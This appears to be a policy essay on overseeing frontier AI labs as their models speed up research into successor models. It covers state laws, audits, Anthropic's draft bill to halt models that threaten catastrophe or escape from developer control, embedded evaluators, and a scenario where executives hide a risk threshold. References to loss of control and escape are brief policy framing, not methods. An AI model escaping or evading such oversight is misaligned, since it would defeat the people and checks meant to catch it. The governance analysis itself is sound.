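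SB 53 applies to developers of the largest models and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that SB 53 and New York's law both cover risks from internal use, including loss of control. The largest developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of internal risk, normally every three months. But each company decides what its plan says, and Ball notes that California has no way to verify that the company follows it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

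Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says the plans Illinois requires must also cover the review of risks before "significant internal use". The two Californian bills concern who does the checking. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state.

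The EU AI Act gives officials more power but over a narrower range of models. The Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, evaluate it, and have it restricted or withdrawn from the European market. But the act exempts research and development before a model goes on sale. One of its recitals also excludes a model that a company builds and uses only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product. A lawyer could argue that a model which writes most of its successor's code is essential to the product, but no court has settled this. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice agree to assess risks during development, and the code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider.

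The White House Accord, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed in September, also covers training. The signatories promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the whole process, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and still keep its promise.

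Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, runs the new federal office, the Super Intelligence Force. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and recommend what the government should do. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* says the administration isn't presenting the office as a conventional regulator. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Clayton has also rejected a pause and argues that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI. But product liability is a poor fit for a model that has no customers.

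Older powers have had more effect. US export controls forced Anthropic to halt access to two of its models on 12 June, and it restored access on 1 July, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports. Washington can move quickly, but in this case it halted access to finished models, not research. Zvi Mowshowitz reports a more ambitious effort in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Eight states are suing OpenAI and want a judge to forbid it to create models capable of recursive self-improvement until it can ensure that those models will be aligned with human values. If the states win, a court will have stopped internal research without an AI law that provides for stopping it.

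### Eighteen months in Illinois

The first Illinois audits fall due from 1 January 2028, about 18 months after the governor signed the law. If AI development moves at twice its earlier pace throughout, the companies will make three years' worth of earlier progress in that time:

$$18 \text{ months} \times 2 = 36 \text{ months}$$

METR's plausible range for Anthropic's speedup runs from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, so the 18-month wait would allow as much progress as about 23 to 54 months at that pace. In Anthropic's example, effective scale normally grows ninefold a year. Over 18 months, it would grow 27-fold at the old pace and 729-fold at twice that pace.

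Audits also take time. If a company's first report appeared at the end of 2028, it would come 30 months after the signature. If progress ran at twice its earlier pace, those 30 months would bring as much progress as five years did before, and each later annual audit would cover two years' worth. A discussion draft in Congress would have required audits every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Each of those audits would cover one year's worth.

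Illinois had a reason to wait, because few people are qualified to do these audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says that auditors need proven competence in frontier model safety, that they and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and that their pay can't depend on the result. Many people with that competence have worked for the companies and may still own shares, so an audit that started next month might be worthless.

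The audit's scope is a more lasting limitation than its date. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor reports on whether the company complied with its own plan, recommends improvements and assesses its internal controls. A company whose plan sets no limit on the pace of automated research could pass every audit while speeding up that research.

### The draft bill from Anthropic

In October, Politico published details of a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers, and the company confirmed that the draft was its own. The bill would create a dedicated federal power to halt a dangerous model, including one in internal use, but would make that power difficult to use. No American law now provides such a power.

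Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* describes a proposal under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court in Washington for an order to halt a model. It could seek the order only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or an escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could halt a model. Independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the department.

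According to Wiblin, the government would bear a heavy burden of proof. It would have to explain specifically how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that no milder measure would work. The judge would decide from scratch, without deferring to the department's experts. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it.

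A year-long halt would therefore take nine successive orders. If the government had a 90% chance of winning each time, and the results were independent, it would keep the halt in place for the whole year with a probability of

$$0.9^{9} \approx 39\%$$

Real rulings wouldn't be independent, since evidence that persuaded a judge in March would probably persuade the same judge in May. But the calculation shows that a short expiry date favours the developer even when the government usually wins.

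The word "imminent" is harder to apply to recursive self-improvement, because a fault that builds up over several generations of models has no date on which it becomes a catastrophe. An official who knew that a company's research had tripled in speed, and that its staff no longer understood it, would have good reason to be alarmed but would probably lack the grounds to issue an order.

The draft would also override state rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which make up most of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Another clause lists the states' power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Wiblin explains that in the leaked text this clause isn't connected to the part that overrides state law, so the states would keep that power. He thinks the drafters meant to take it away.

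Critics objected most to this combination. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi's collection of responses to the draft, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin says that it would leave people less protected from catastrophe than existing law does. He adds that under the draft the judge must consider the harm a halt would do to the developer, but is not told to consider the harm of letting the developer continue. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI calls the bill "pretty reasonable" and likes its rules on auditors' access to information, but he finds it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, and is surprised that it doesn't require auditors to hold a government licence. Without that requirement, he expects auditors to compete for customers by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

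Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied publicly that the draft turned the company's published framework into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted. He agreed that the bar for halting a model can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power, but he wanted to guard against abuse, and he compared the procedure to emergency orders on workplace safety. He promised clearer wording on the states' role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating whether companies can shut a model down. Zvi answers that workplace inspectors can get a temporary order before the employer has had a hearing. Such an order lasts five days at most, so the comparison supports Zvi's position on speed but not on duration.

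Anthropic has reason to fear abuse of the power to halt models. The Trump administration barred it from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its best models in June, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. That experience supports review by a judge but not shutting out the states, because a company that fears one hostile administration should want that power spread more widely. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general petition the same federal court, which would keep the judge's review without relying on a single administration.

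Anthropic's earlier statements are also hard to reconcile with the draft. In June it said that Congress shouldn't override state law without passing a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic wrote that regulators should be able to update rules as AI advances, but Bullock found almost no such power in the draft.

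The draft may matter less after November's elections. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws and to require disclosure and audits specifically for recursive self-improvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Her Republican co-author hasn't agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67 if every member votes. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in early December on what a final law would contain.

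### Companies and named supervisors

A company's own staff are far better placed than any outsider to notice when a model misbehaves, understand the model and stop it, which they can do in minutes if the shutdown switch works. But the people with the power to stop it usually own shares in the company, and nobody outside the company elected or appointed them to accept risks for the public. A board can supervise them, but its members have the same financial interest or depend on people who do.

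National Law Review suggests copying a partial remedy from financial regulation. Brokers have to name the individuals who supervise their automated trading systems, and a firm can't escape liability by blaming the software. An AI company could likewise name a senior person who answers for each highly autonomous system, understands it well enough to know when to step in, and has the authority to pause it. The company could also require documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds a successor. Regulators would always know whom to question, so they wouldn't have to understand every technical detail.

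The remedy takes little effort and would have helped at OpenAI in September, when staff were confused about whether anyone should have stopped a run. But it works only if someone outside the firm can punish a supervisor for failing to act, and AI has no such body. Even in finance, punishment comes late. In August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. More than a year later, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm $12 million. The threat of a fine may make supervisors more careful, but a fine can't undo a single, irreversible failure.

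### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Ball compares today's AI companies to a Walmart that has to publish its accounts but has no auditor, so nobody can check the figures. When OpenAI released its first model under SB 53's disclosure rules, people argued online about whether it had followed its own safety policy, and no one was responsible for settling the question. Ball wants private auditors under public oversight, as in accounting, and estimates that audits cost listed companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average. He got that figure with help from an AI agent, so it is only a rough guide. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, 0.1% would be $500,000. That would pay for perhaps two specialists, who could check only a small part of the work at a company running thousands of agents.

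Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access to its internal systems and data, would provide better oversight than evaluators who visit once a year. They could learn of a decision before it was final, ask the engineers about it the same day, and notice if a safety check was dropped without announcement. Anthropic committed in September to giving embedded evaluators access, and OpenAI promised to do the same. In November, Zvi described OpenAI's new evaluators as "somewhat embedded".

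Nobody outside the companies can force either one to keep this promise or decide how much the evaluators see and publish, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed. An evaluator who works among a company's staff may also come to share their view of what is normal. Each evaluator also adds an insider account that an attacker could steal, which slightly increases the risk that Sarma and colleagues describe.

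Bodkin and colleagues cite a proposal by Anthropic's Jack Clark and their co-author Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, for governments to license private bodies to verify developers' compliance. Licensing addresses Bullock's worry about cheap audits because the government can withdraw an auditor's licence. It would also give auditors a public mandate, which a contract with the company can't provide. Auditors would still need someone with the power to act on their findings.

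### Whether governments are competent

In February, before he joined OpenAI, Ball wrote that if officials tried to design safety standards for frontier AI that improved on what the companies already do, they would probably make safety and security worse. He argued that regulators know less than the companies and that AI will change which standards are possible and desirable. He preferred to trust the companies with the details and verify that they do what they say.

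He is probably right about detailed technical rules. Anthropic needed several attempts to define its own research threshold, and it has far more information than any ministry. But many useful government measures require less expertise. An official can require a company to report its automation figures, check in its logs that it waited 14 days before using a new model, or forbid it to dismiss an evaluator. Governments can also hire experts, as Britain did for its AI Security Institute.

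Governments' second weakness, which better staff wouldn't fix, is that they want their own country to win the AI race. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that Clayton, who has no background in the technology industry, told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". An official whose job is to keep America ahead isn't independent of the race, even if they own no shares in AI companies. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are also customers for the models. State governments have less of a conflict of interest, though California collects a lot of tax from AI companies.

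Legislatures can move faster than their reputation suggests. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to bill in seven weeks. But Congress hadn't passed it by December, and METR's estimate implies that Anthropic made as much progress in those seven weeks as it previously made in about three months.

### What the public can do

The public has the best claim to decide, but it has the least information because it doesn't see the models, and most people couldn't interpret the logs if they saw them. According to AP, a September poll found that 64% of Americans think AI has been developing too fast. Legislators can infer from the poll that voters want something done, but not which training run to stop.

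Members of the public can't enforce the new laws either. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and the Illinois and New York laws both expressly bar private lawsuits, as Wilson Sonsini explains. California lets employees sue if their company retaliates against them for reporting a danger. For everyone else, the practical routes are elections, protest and pressure on an attorney general. These can change who holds power over the companies in a year or two, which is fast enough to affect policy but too slow to affect a single model.

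### A threshold crossed in secret

Suppose a private company in California, with more than $500 million in revenue and customers in Illinois, has promised in its published plan to add safeguards once AI doubles the pace of its research. On 1 March 2027, its internal figures show that this has happened. The executives decide to say nothing and add no safeguards.

On that day, only the executives and some of the research staff know, and only they can stop. If the company has embedded evaluators, they may notice within days or weeks. The evaluators can complain to the managers who made the decision, and perhaps to the board. Whether they can tell anyone else depends on their contract.

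A worried employee could tell California's attorney general, and a report is more likely when more people know. If 200 people know, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting in a given quarter, the chance of at least one report is about 87%, compared with about 10% if only ten know. A company that wanted to keep the figures secret would restrict them to a few people, and could call this good security. SB 53 also protects mainly the employees who work on these risks, so an engineer who came across the figures by chance might have less protection.

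The company has to send California its next summary of internal risks by about 1 June. If it counts faster research as a catastrophic risk and reports it honestly, a state office learns of it after three months, during which the company will have made as much progress as it previously made in six. If the company leaves it out, the office has no independent data to check the summary against. Crossing the threshold isn't in itself a safety incident, so the faster deadlines for reporting incidents don't apply.

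The Illinois auditor could arrive in January 2028, after the company has made 20 months of progress. A good auditor would find the broken promise. The company would then have to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Unless an employee talks, most people would first hear about the broken promise then. Rivals may have guessed earlier from the quality of the company's new models.

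Officials would have limited options at that point. The attorneys general could seek fines for breaking the plan. They could also ask a court to halt the research, as the eight states are doing with OpenAI, and wait for a ruling. Under Anthropic's draft bill, federal officials could apply for an order only if they could point to an imminent catastrophe, and a speedup alone wouldn't qualify. If the company had never made the promise, nobody would have a broken plan to cite, so companies have a reason to promise little.

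### Sharing responsibility

The case for sharing responsibility is that each party falls short in a different way. Companies can supply the data and operate the switch, licensed auditors can check the companies' claims, governments can set and enforce the limit, and the public can choose and dismiss governments. Each would do what it is best placed to do, and the others could catch its failures. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, which give all four a common starting point.

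Shared responsibility can also mean that nobody acts. Suppose each of four bodies would stop a dangerous run 70% of the time if it alone were responsible. If all four stayed that alert and acted independently, at least one would act more than 99% of the time. But if each relied on the others, and its own chance of acting fell to 20%, the figure would be

$$1 - 0.8^{4} \approx 59\%$$

That is worse than one body acting alone. If stopping the run required all four to agree, even alert bodies would stop it only $0.7^4$, or 24%, of the time.

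Something like this happened with Astra. The outside testers could only report their doubts, OpenAI released the model anyway, and no official had a duty to respond.

One way to reduce the danger is to make stopping the default. An alert from the company's monitors, a failing grade from an auditor or an overdue report would each halt the work automatically, and it would resume only when a named person outside the company signed for it. This would cause more false alarms. If each of the three triggers had a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given month, a company would face at least one needless halt in about 14% of months. Companies would press for weaker triggers, and a government worried about China might agree with them. The person who signs would also be pressed to do so quickly, and would need a salary, a staff and a term of office that neither the company nor the president could cut.
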